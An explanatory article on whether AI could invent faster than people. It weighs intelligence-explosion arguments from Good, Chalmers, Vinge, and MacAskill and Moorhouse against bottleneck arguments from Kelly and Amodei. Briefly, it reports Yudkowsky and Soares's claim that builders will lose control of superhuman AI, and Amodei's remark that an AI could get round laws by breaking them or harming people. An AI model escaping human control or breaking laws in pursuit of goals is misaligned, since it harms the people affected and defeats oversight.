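# Could AI systems invent faster than people can follow, and does invention depend on human knowledge?

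## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help produce new algorithms, proofs, drugs and materials, and people disagree about how much they could speed up invention as a whole. The idea that a machine might take over invention entirely goes back to the mid-1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, rejects Good's argument in the Taipei Times (2026), partly because inventors rely on know-how that nobody has written down.

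The question has two parts. The first is whether machines that invent and improve themselves could do so much faster than people ever have. The second is whether invention needs knowledge that people build up, hold and understand. If it does, invention may never get far ahead of people, however fast the machines are.

Most of the systems in question are built around a large language model, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text until it can write, translate, summarise and answer questions. An AI agent is a system that carries out a longer job with little or no human oversight. It can use software tools, take actions on the web, create files or hand tasks to other agents, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Compute means the chips, software and data centres needed to build and run AI. AI researchers also need it for their experiments.

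### Invention, innovation and diffusion

An invention is a new device, method, substance, algorithm or proof that works. Innovation means bringing it into use, and diffusion means its spread. These stages can be decades apart, as they were for the ballpoint pen, though people treat them as one in everyday speech.

In October 1888, the American John J. Loud patented a pen with a small steel ball in a socket. It could write on wood and coarse wrapping paper, as Loud wanted, but it was too rough for letters. The pen was not commercially viable, and the patent lapsed. The Hungarian newspaper editor László Bíró later noticed how quickly newspaper ink dried, and with help from his brother György he developed a thick ink that a rolling ball could spread evenly. Bíró filed for a British patent in June 1938.

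Innovation followed in the 1940s, when the brothers set up a company in Argentina and sold the pen there. In October 1945 the American businessman Milton Reynolds began selling a rival version in a New York department store for $12.50. Diffusion went less smoothly. Thousands of people bought the Reynolds pen in its first week, but the early American ballpoints disappointed their owners and sales soon collapsed. The cheap Bic Cristal arrived in 1950, and its maker sold the hundred-billionth in 2006.

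Bíró's patent came 50 years after Loud's. Ballpoints went on sale in New York seven years later, and the hundred-billionth Cristal followed 61 years after that. A machine that produced Bíró's ink formula in an afternoon could have greatly shortened the first interval, but it would have shortened the other two much less.

### How long people have taken

The human time scale is the months to decades that people have needed to think of, test and adopt a new thing. Some of that time passes before anyone has the idea. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter *Construction Physics*, tried to measure this wait in *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, which the blog (Roughly) Daily excerpts. Potter took a list of major inventions up to 1970 and used Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, to estimate when each could first have appeared, given the science and technology it needed. He obtained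 two estimated dates for each of 166 inventions, the earliest at which it was plausible and the earliest at which it would have been straightforward.

Most of the waits were short. Nine in ten of the inventions appeared within 50 years of their straightforward date, and more than half within ten. The waits also shrank over time. All 60 inventions from after 1900 came within 50 years of their straightforward date, and three quarters came within ten. Thirty inventions lagged their earliest plausible date by more than a century, but 29 of them date from before 1900. Medical inventions waited longest. Potter suspects this was partly because experimenting on patients was dangerous, and gives the example of Hanaoka Seishu, who crippled his mother and blinded his wife while working out the dose for a general anaesthetic.

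These dates are an AI model's guesses, and Potter is not certain they are right. The list also includes only things that were eventually invented. It leaves out any idea that has been feasible since, say, 1930 but that nobody has had yet, which probably makes the waits look shorter than they are. The length of a wait also depends heavily on what counts as the invention. The ballpoint is among the longest-delayed items on Potter's list only because the list uses Loud's 1888 version. Claude's own notes put a useful ballpoint much later.

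Even this rough picture helps show how much a faster inventor could gain. If most modern inventions appeared within a decade of becoming straightforward, a machine that only spotted opportunities sooner would have saved about ten years on each, and often less. Inventors were mostly waiting for components. The aeroplane needed a light enough engine, and the turbojet needed better compressors and heat-resistant steels. In Potter's results, missing technology held inventions back far more often than missing science did. But these components are inventions too, so a machine that produced them sooner would also bring forward everything that depends on them. Potter's figures set no upper limit on that gain.

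The waits after an invention tend to be longer. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an August 2026 blog post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, gives these rules of thumb: a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, software takes twenty or more to reach mass adoption, and a technology takes over fifty to reshape an economy. Software takes that long even though an extra copy costs nothing to make. Hardware is slower still. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and in 2026 Waymo, the clear American leader, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

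Brooks chose these cases to make a point, not as a systematic sample of technologies. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, he replied that people had made the same mistake about every earlier technology. Potter's shrinking gaps do not settle the question, because they are waits before an invention, while Brooks is mostly talking about the wait after it.

### What a partial speed-up buys

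The time an invention takes divides into thinking, testing and adopting. Thinking covers reading, calculating, designing and interpreting results. Testing covers the time when a cell culture grows, a prototype runs or a patient takes a drug. Adopting covers everything between a working invention and its ordinary use.

Suppose a project takes ten years, with six spent thinking and four spent waiting for tests. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, those six years shrink to about three weeks, but the tests still take four years. The project as a whole is then only about 2.5 times faster. A step that doesn't speed up, and so limits how fast the whole project can go, is called a bottleneck.

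| Change to the project | Thinking (years) | Testing (years) | Total (years) | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 | 2.2 times |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.06 | 4 | 4.06 | 2.5 times |
| Thinking 100 times faster, half the testing | 0.06 | 2 | 2.06 | 4.9 times |

If a share *p* of the time speeds up by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. As *s* grows, the gain approaches 1 / (1 − *p*), which is 2.5 for this project, so going from 10 times to 100 times faster thinking saves only about half a year. The time needed for adoption reduces the gain further. If the result takes another twenty years to spread, which is Brooks's figure for software, thinking 100 times faster cuts the total from 30 years to 24.06.

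The formula can also be used to test forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of compressing 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, which cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* calls a powerful vision. If advances in biology follow one another like the steps of the project above, this tenfold speedup is possible only if the parts AI can't speed up account for at most a tenth of the original time. Anyone who accepts the forecast therefore has to think that AI can shorten most of the waiting in biology or find ways around it.

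That is possible, because the simple arithmetic assumes a fixed number of tests. Some tests only rule out bad ideas that a better thinker might have rejected without testing. In the last row of the table, halving the testing time nearly doubles the gain. How much testing AI could remove is an empirical question.

The calculation also covers only one project. A company with enough compute and laboratories could run a thousand such projects in parallel and finish a thousand inventions in about four years, although each would still take at least 4.06 years. So people could lose track of what machines were inventing even if each invention took years.

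### Two senses of "human-scale knowledge"

The term "human-scale knowledge" is also ambiguous. It can mean accumulated human knowledge, which is everything people have recorded or can do that an inventor may draw on. A large language model takes in much of the recorded part through its training text, but the record leaves things out. Anyone could read how a ballpoint pen worked, but that was not enough to make a good one. In the 2010s, Chinese factories made most of the world's ballpoint pens but still imported the tips from Germany, Switzerland and Japan, because they could not machine tips precisely enough. A Chinese steelmaker produced the country's first fully home-made ballpoint in 2016, 78 years after Bíró filed his patent.

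The phrase can also mean human understanding, people's grasp of how and why an invention works. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. Prescriptive knowledge is the recipe, drawing or instruction that makes a thing work, and propositional knowledge is the account of nature that explains why it works. Both belong to the accumulated stock of knowledge, but only propositional knowledge counts as understanding in this sense. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), Mokyr found that before the Industrial Revolution people mostly had the recipe without the explanation.

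An invention can work before anyone understands it. The historian David Edgerton points out in *The Shock of the Old* (2008) that flight came before aeronautical engineering, photography long before a theory of the photographic process, and solid-state devices before solid-state physics.

Mokyr argues that when inventors didn't know why an invention worked, they found it hard to build on and wasted effort on projects that a better theory would have ruled out, such as perpetual motion machines. Understanding let them make steady improvements, as engineers did with the steam engine once they understood atmospheric pressure and vacuums. It can also help new ideas get adopted. In the 19th century, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis saw that fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, but he couldn't explain why. The Nobel Prize background paper suggests that his ideas might have had an impact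 sooner with an explanation.

Human knowledge can be present in one of these two senses and entirely absent in the other. A model that had absorbed every chemistry paper might propose a catalyst that no chemist can explain. The invention would depend on accumulated human knowledge, but not on people understanding the result. A machine that started with no human knowledge might also invent a mechanism that any engineer would understand immediately. The two senses also involve different limits on speed. A machine that needs accumulated human knowledge may have to wait for people to learn something new or reveal what they know. If it needs human understanding, the wait comes after the invention, while people work out whether to trust it and how to build on it.

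### Four views

Most people who argue about these questions hold one of four views, or some mixture of them. Some follow Good in thinking that machines could invent at machine speed, because once AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Others think that experiments and institutions set the pace, since cells take days to grow and regulators take months to decide, however fast the thinking becomes. A third group, which includes Frey, thinks that invention depends on knowledge only people hold. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down and often cannot. A fourth group, mostly economists, starts from the finding, summarised in Not Boring's *what do you do with an idea*, that it takes more and more researchers to produce the same number of new ideas. They think the outcome depends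 on whether AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

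## The view that machines could invent at machine speed

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reached his "last invention" in five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
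4. Those machines could design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So once people have built the first ultraintelligent machine, they need never invent anything again.

The opening steps need little defence, since one is a definition and the other is hard to deny. The argument depends mainly on the claim that improvement continues until people are far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) came to much the same view in *The Singularity*, where he set the argument out formally and separated two claims that Good had combined. The first is that somebody will build a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person, which Chalmers finds plausible because the brain is itself a machine that people could in time imitate. The second, which he calls the key claim, is that such a machine will lead to machines as far above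 the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. This depends on how much better each design is and how long it takes, as well as on better designers making better designs.

A series of improvements can go on for ever without getting very far. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse give an example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which makes a detailed modern case for very fast invention. Suppose the first generation of machine researchers makes the next twice as able, but that generation manages only a 50% gain. If the gains keep halving, to 25%, 12.5% and so on, every generation is better than the last, but none reaches five times the ability of the first. Similarly, Xerox's first successful plain-paper photocopier, launched in 1959, must have saved the company's own engineers some time as they developed the next model, but it did not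 set off runaway progress in photocopiers.

For progress in AI software to keep accelerating on its own, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance, and this has to hold over many doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse read the existing estimates as suggesting that performance generally does at least double, and they put the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration at about even. Chalmers thinks Good's argument is most open to attack here, because a critic can deny that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence.

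Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which each generation of machines takes less time to design than the last. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described the idea in 1985, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky summarized it in a few lines in 1996. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and machines do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed would pass every finite limit within four years.

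The laws of physics rule that out, as Chalmers says. The calculation also assumes that only thinking takes time. If manufacturing each new chip adds a fixed six months, the doublings must be at least six months apart. Speed would still go from doubling every two and a half years to doubling nearly twice a year, so this kind of bottleneck would slow the explosion but still leave it very fast.

### Vinge's version

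In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) compared the speed of machine invention with the earlier speed-up from animals to people. Animals adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation in the world. People can ask "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines to run such mental simulations much faster still, and thought the break with the human past would be as sharp as the one between people and other animals. Developments that people had expected to take a million years might then arrive within a century.

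The analogy holds only where a simulation can replace a trial. Vinge also recognized that speed alone has limits. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weakly" superhuman, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to a single human insight. He cared most about machines that would think better as well as faster.

Advocates of this view have a poor record of predicting when such machines will arrive. Good guessed 1978 in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), and three years later he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by the end of the century. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay gave 2021. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, so his window is still open. The missed dates are a reason to distrust forecasts of arrival, but they are much weaker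 evidence about how fast progress would be afterwards.

### What machine inventors would have that people lack

Faster thought is the most obvious advantage. Good expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as a neuron. A mind that ran a million times faster than a person's would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. But one thought may take a huge number of component operations, so Good's ratio doesn't directly measure how much faster a machine would think.

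Copying may matter more. It takes about 25 years to raise and educate a scientist, and each new one has to start from the beginning. A company that has trained one capable model can run as many copies as it has chips for, without training each one. Training could also involve far more study than fits into a human life. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a machine that spends the equivalent of a million years studying a branch of mathematics only five years old, or thousands of human lifetimes on a single problem. It could also be an expert in many fields and apply ideas from one to another.

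Machines could also share results more easily than human committees, which have to communicate through what Good called "the slow medium of speech". He thought machines might link up so closely that whether they counted as one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

A reader commenting on the online post *Rebooting the singularity* objects that two human researchers bring different ideas and backgrounds to a problem, while two copies of one AI are clones. Numbers can also be a poor substitute for quality. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a "world" team in which tens of thousands of people voted on moves suggested by four strong players. MacAskill and Moorhouse use that game to show how much a better mind is worth, but it also suggests that a million copies of a mediocre inventor might not equal one great one.

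When a country expands its research workforce, later recruits tend to be less able than earlier ones. The economists Ekerdt and Wu, whom MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, attribute about half of the apparent diminishing returns from adding researchers to this decline in ability. A company that copied its best AI system for research would avoid the decline, because every copy would be as able as the original.

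### Effort before and after parity

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year. They measure this effort by how many human researchers, working remotely, it would take to make the same contribution. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they use 4% in their calculations.

That figure combines two trends: the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the models become about ten times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 came out in late 2022, it cost $20 to process a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). By early 2025, a better-scoring model cost about $0.04. If developers used all these gains to run more copies, and research kept the same share of the chips, the population of AI researchers would grow 25-fold a year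 (2.5 × 10).

Now suppose that AI and human research effort become equal, at 100 units each. This is how total effort changes around that moment at 4% and 25-fold growth:

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Total compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before parity | 92.5 | 0.16 | 92.6 | 1.04 times |
| One year before | 96.2 | 4 | 100.2 | 1.08 times |
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 200 | 2 times |
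| One year after | 104 | 2,500 | 2,604 | 13 times |
| Two years after | 108.2 | 62,500 | 62,608 | 24 times |

AI effort grows at the same rate throughout the table. Two years before parity, it is still under 0.2% of the total, so anyone watching only the total would see almost nothing unusual. Three years later, the total is 28 times larger. On this arithmetic, slow progress in science as a whole would be poor evidence that a rapid acceleration was far away.

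The tenfold efficiency figure is uncertain. The price comparison uses models' scores on a broad test of knowledge, and research may not get cheaper as quickly as passing tests does. In the current web version of the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse add that such tests don't measure long, complicated projects or knowledge that is hard to write down, and that returns from larger training runs may be falling. Parity is also a forecast, which they thought in 2025 was likely to come true within two decades and possibly well within one.

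### From effort to a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "a century of progress in a decade" to mean a pace at which the progress of the hundred years after 1925 would have taken ten years. At that pace, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have come in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929.

To work out how much research effort that would take, they borrow a formula from growth economics:

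growth rate of technology = *α* × *S*^0.75 / *A*^2.4

Here *S* is total research effort, *A* is the current level of technology, and *α* is a constant. The exponent 0.75 means extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Dividing by *A*^2.4 means new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. When effort grows 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A century at that rate multiplies the level of technology by about 3.5.

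Making progress ten times faster straight away takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the effort. To hold that pace, effort has to keep growing by 40% a year, because ideas would also be getting harder to find ten times faster. Over the decade that growth multiplies effort by about 29, bringing the total to 21.5 × 29, or roughly 620 times the original effort. If the increase comes gradually instead, effort has to about double every year, which is roughly a thousandfold rise in ten years. The paper then multiplies this by ten to allow for experiments and equipment, which gives 10,000.

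They compare this with a deliberately cautious scenario for the decade after parity. In it, training runs have stopped growing and AI does not set off a self-sustaining acceleration, but each year the chips for running models double and efficiency improves 2.5-fold. AI effort then grows 5-fold a year, or about ten million-fold in ten years, which is a thousand times the 10,000-fold rise they need. (One passage gives the cautious figure as ten billion-fold, which doesn't match their own table.) They calculate that ten million-fold growth would yield more than three hundred years of progress in ten, using the formula without the allowance for experiments.

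The claim is about average progress across technologies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to advance much faster than drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow. They accept that a "century in a decade" could include no progress in medicine if other fields moved fast enough, though someone waiting for a cure might reasonably not call that a century of progress.

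### Days or a decade

The cautious scenario requires AI that can do researchers' thinking, followed by ten years of fast growth in the amount of that AI. It does not involve the kind of runaway Good described, so a person could reject the intelligence explosion and still expect a century of progress in a decade. The strong form of the view, in which machines transform the world within days or months, requires both the runaway and gains that do not shrink from one generation to the next.

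Vinge was considering the strong form of this view when he asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman machine. Chalmers thought "within years" a reasonable guess for the leap to vastly superhuman AI, and noted that some people would say days. The best-known living advocate of very rapid self-improvement is Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He has dropped the 1996 argument from chip speeds, and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he instead asks how much a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is chiefly about control. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. That could happen at many different speeds.

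MacAskill and Moorhouse hold the moderate form of this view, over a span of about a decade. So does Amodei, whose forecast for biology is on a similar scale. Many people in the industry also worry about a sharp acceleration. In *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, Booth (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research, while people building AI fear that progress will soon "accelerate violently".

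AI researchers as a group have been less sure. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked them about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly right. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years. These medians have hardly moved since 2016. They fit the moderate form of this view much better than the strong one, although most recent progress in AI came after the survey.

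David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks that predicting such rapid progress even over a span of years goes too far. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not produced strong enough evidence for it.

### Does more effort mean more invention?

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that a thousand times the research effort need not produce a thousand times the invention, and the formula already allows for this. It raises effort to the power of 0.75, so a hundred times the effort makes research only about 30 times faster, even before ideas get harder to find. Their case rests on the size of the increase. They argue that if effort grows ten million-fold, most of it can be wasted and enough will remain to make invention much faster.

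That answer depends on the exponent staying the same over a range nobody has observed. They take the exponent, 0.75, from earlier economists and say it is difficult to estimate. The number of researchers worldwide has grown about 20-fold since 1930, and the formula has to hold for an increase half a million times larger than that.

In a footnote they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different curve, on which each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the speed of progress. They match it to the original curve at today's level of effort, so the two would be hard to tell apart now. Leaving aside the growing difficulty of finding ideas, a ten-million-fold rise in effort makes progress nearly 180,000 times faster on the original curve and 13 times faster on the new one.

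Progress would reach even that speed only at the end of the decade. If effort climbs steadily, the pace over the ten years would average about seven times today's, which gives 70 years of progress. The total would be lower still if new ideas become harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this curve their case "no longer seems clear". The curve is based on the idea that a growing number of AI researchers would first do the work that can be done in parallel, then mostly wait for experiments that have to be run one after another.

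## The view that experiments and institutions set the pace

A second view is that the outside world limits how fast anyone can invent, largely because experiments take time. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued for this view in *Thinkism*, which he posted on his blog, The Technium, on 29 September 2008. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems.

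### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. He was answering a scenario from people who expected an intelligence explosion. In it, such an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and learns to design artificial proteins in a few hours more. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier and, once mixed, assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced ones.

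He thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with work. Nobody fully knows how cells age, and in his view no mind could find out just by reading the scientific literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. An AI also couldn't produce working fusion in a day by thinking about past nuclear experiments. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take at least days and often years.

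An AI might try to avoid the wait by simulating the cell. Kelly expects that people will manage this someday, and that the simulation will run much faster than life. But somebody still has to check it against real cells, which grow at their own speed. A program might simulate a mouse's whole life in a minute, but real mice live for two or three years, so it would take that long to check the program.

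A reader of the copy Kelly later put on Substack objects that once a model captures a large part of reality, experimenting on the model is a kind of thinking. The objection has some force, because much of the checking has to be done only once. Researchers may have to spend three years confirming that a model predicts ageing in mice before they can trust its first answer, but the next thousand answers might take an afternoon. Those later answers can be trusted only if the questions are similar to the ones already checked, so a drug that acts in a new way would need more tests in mice.

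Kelly accepts that a machine could in principle be cleverer than people, and thinks one could well exist before 2045. He has no doubt that it would speed up science, and he expects it to ask questions that no person would. But he rejects the idea of instant results. His argument is strong against Vinge's "day or two" but much weaker against a century of progress in a decade, because it shows that there is a minimum time without estimating how long that is.

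Kelly (2017) later listed five assumptions behind the expectation that superhuman AI would arrive soon. One was that an exploding superintelligence could solve most human problems. He thought the assumptions might turn out to be true but had no evidence yet.

### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei starts from much the same limits, but he estimates how much AI could still speed up progress. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* considers what might happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He uses the term for a system that is cleverer than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed.

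Amodei rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little because data and social factors already limit progress. To find out where the truth lies between them, he borrows the economic concept of marginal return, the gain from adding one more of something. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much if it has run out of planes. Amodei proposes asking, in the same way, how much being cleverer helps with a particular task, and how soon. He lists five things that could hold a very intelligent machine back.

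Kelly stressed one limit, the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at a fixed rate, and hardware, materials and dealings with other people also cause delays. Scientists often need many experiments that each build on the last. Amodei concludes that a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

The need for data is a separate problem, which Amodei illustrates with almost the same example as Kelly. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might do little better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

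Amodei uses "intrinsic complexity" to mean that some systems are chaotic or unpredictable, so that even a vastly better mind gains little. His example is the three-body problem of predicting how three objects will move under one another's gravity. Small errors in such a system grow exponentially. If they grow tenfold every week, a forecaster with starting measurements a thousand times more precise can predict only three weeks further ahead, and one with measurements a million times more precise only six.

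Constraints from humans include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei gives the example of legal requirements on clinical trials, which test treatments on people. He also thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back technologies that work well, including nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. An AI could get past some of these constraints by breaking the law or harming people, but he assumes the AI shares human values and would not want to.

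The last limit is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Chips also become unreliable when too many transistors are packed into each square centimetre.

Amodei thinks that most of these limits would hold a powerful AI back heavily at first, but that it would gradually find ways round them. It might develop a test on cells in a dish to study what scientists can now study only in live animals, or help to build the bigger accelerator. It might also help to improve the clinical trial system, or to create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. He regards only the laws of physics as absolute limits. His disagreement with Kelly is then about how long it would take to get round the others.

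### Ten animal studies

Suppose a new treatment needs ten animal studies of six months each, and researchers can't design a study until they have the results of the one before, a constraint called serial dependence. The studies take five years, however fast the designer thinks. If people also need six months to interpret each result and plan the next study, the whole project takes ten years. A designer who thinks 100 times faster would do each six months of thinking in under two days and finish the project in five years and 18 days, and thinking even faster could save at most those 18 days.

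Suppose that five of the studies don't depend on one another. The laboratory can run those five together in the first six months and the other five in sequence, which cuts the total to three years. If the first five don't affect the design of the others either, the laboratory can run them alongside the sequence, and the total falls to two and a half years. Neither change needs a cleverer designer, though the laboratory would need more animals, space and staff at one time.

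A rich enough laboratory could also run follow-up studies before it knew which ones it needed. If each study had three possible results, each requiring a different next study, the laboratory could run the first study and all three possible successors together, then discard two of the successors. It would complete two steps in six months, but with four studies instead of two. Repeating this five times would finish the project in two and a half years with 20 studies. Finishing it in a single six-month round would take 29,524 studies (1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3⁹).

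| How the laboratory works | Studies | Rounds | Time, ignoring thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten studies in sequence | 10 | 10 | 5 years |
| Five together, then five in sequence | 10 | 6 | 3 years |
| Two steps at a time, covering every outcome | 20 | 5 | 2.5 years |
| Four better-chosen studies in sequence | 4 | 4 | 2 years |
| Everything at once, covering every outcome | 29,524 | 1 | 6 months |

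Cleverness matters most in the fourth row of the table. Amodei expects AI to choose experiments better and to learn enough from the first round to focus the second on the key questions. If a better designer needed only four studies, the project would take two years and use fewer animals than before. It is hard to know in advance how often that would be possible.

### Why he still expects a century of biology in a decade

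Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He expects it to include reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, and possibly a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths.

He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that would analyse data, design experiments, invent new ways of measuring and tell people or robots what to do in the laboratory. He says that people often misunderstand him as talking about a tool for analysing data. Many biologists point out that such a tool can't produce more data or improve bad data.

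Amodei's argument for the tenfold figure starts from his estimate that a few discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. These are mainly new tools and techniques, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR, which lets scientists edit genes. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

He gives several reasons. The same few people often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck or a long search. Many came from small projects that looked unpromising at first, so money was probably not the main constraint. Some could have come years sooner. Amodei writes that scientists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing.

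The CRISPR example is weaker than he makes it sound. Scientists first noticed the repeating DNA sequences in the 1980s, but the experiments showing that they help bacteria resist viruses weren't published until 2007. So scientists spent part of the 25 years finding out what CRISPR was. A cleverer reader of the literature might have guessed sooner, and would probably have saved some years, but somebody would still have had to do the experiments.

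Amodei's other main reason is that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another. The earlier rule, that a tenfold gain is possible only if the parts AI can't speed up take at most a tenth of the original time, applies to steps done in sequence. If hundreds of discoveries can be pursued at the same time, a field can advance much faster than any one project within it.

This also explains why Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten and 100 in one are both 100 times the normal pace. Ten years leave room for 20 six-month studies in sequence, while one year leaves room for only two. His milder forecast of a century of progress in a decade can come true only if the longest essential chain of experiments fits into those 20 rounds, or into far fewer if it includes long trials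 on people. Amodei offers his experience as a biologist in support of this, but he doesn't measure any such chain.

Asimov Press's *Levers for Biological Progress* takes the forecast as a target and concludes that meeting it would require much faster experiments and better data, even for research on single cells.

### Trials and regulators

Clinical trials are a harder case, because both biology and institutions slow them down. Amodei blames much of the delay on weak drugs. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it is worth taking. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works five times as well needs about a twenty-fifth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, by Amodei's count, and he thinks two might have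 been enough. He thinks about a year per drug is fast enough for his forecast, with many drugs in trials at once.

Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* replies that a better drug does not by itself make a trial faster. Researchers still have to recruit patients, satisfy unclear regulations and ship temperature-sensitive vials to hospitals in several states. A trial of a much more effective drug would need fewer patients, which should ease some of this work, but the regulations would still be unclear.

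The wait for a trial's outcome is harder to shorten. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, makes this point in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, published in August 2026. A trial meant to show that patients stay free of cancer for five years takes five years. A trial can show sooner that a very effective drug works if the disease kills quickly, since the untreated patients soon do much worse. For a drug that prevents Alzheimer's or slows ageing, both of which Amodei hopes for, the difference could take many years to appear.

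Researchers could shorten the wait by measuring a biomarker, a sign in the body such as the level of a protein, that predicts the outcome years ahead. Powerful AI might help to find one. But as Transformer points out, the data to confirm that it works would have to come from human trials, which are not yet any faster. Kelly raised the same difficulty about simulations, and the answer is the same. The delay is long for the first drug but could be much shorter for later ones.

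### What Amodei has said since 2024

Amodei has kept to his forecast but now puts more weight on institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared political institutions faced with AI to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He warned that regulators were not ready for the number of new products AI would bring, and asked them to fast-track drugs that work very well. Teslo agrees that the trial system needs reform, but while Amodei wants less demanding trials, Teslo wants more and faster early trials on people.

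In August he wrote that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. No drug that its makers call AI-discovered had reached the market by then. In September, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported that he still predicted AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. In October, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) described research partnerships with six organizations and the start of the company's own drug discovery programmes.

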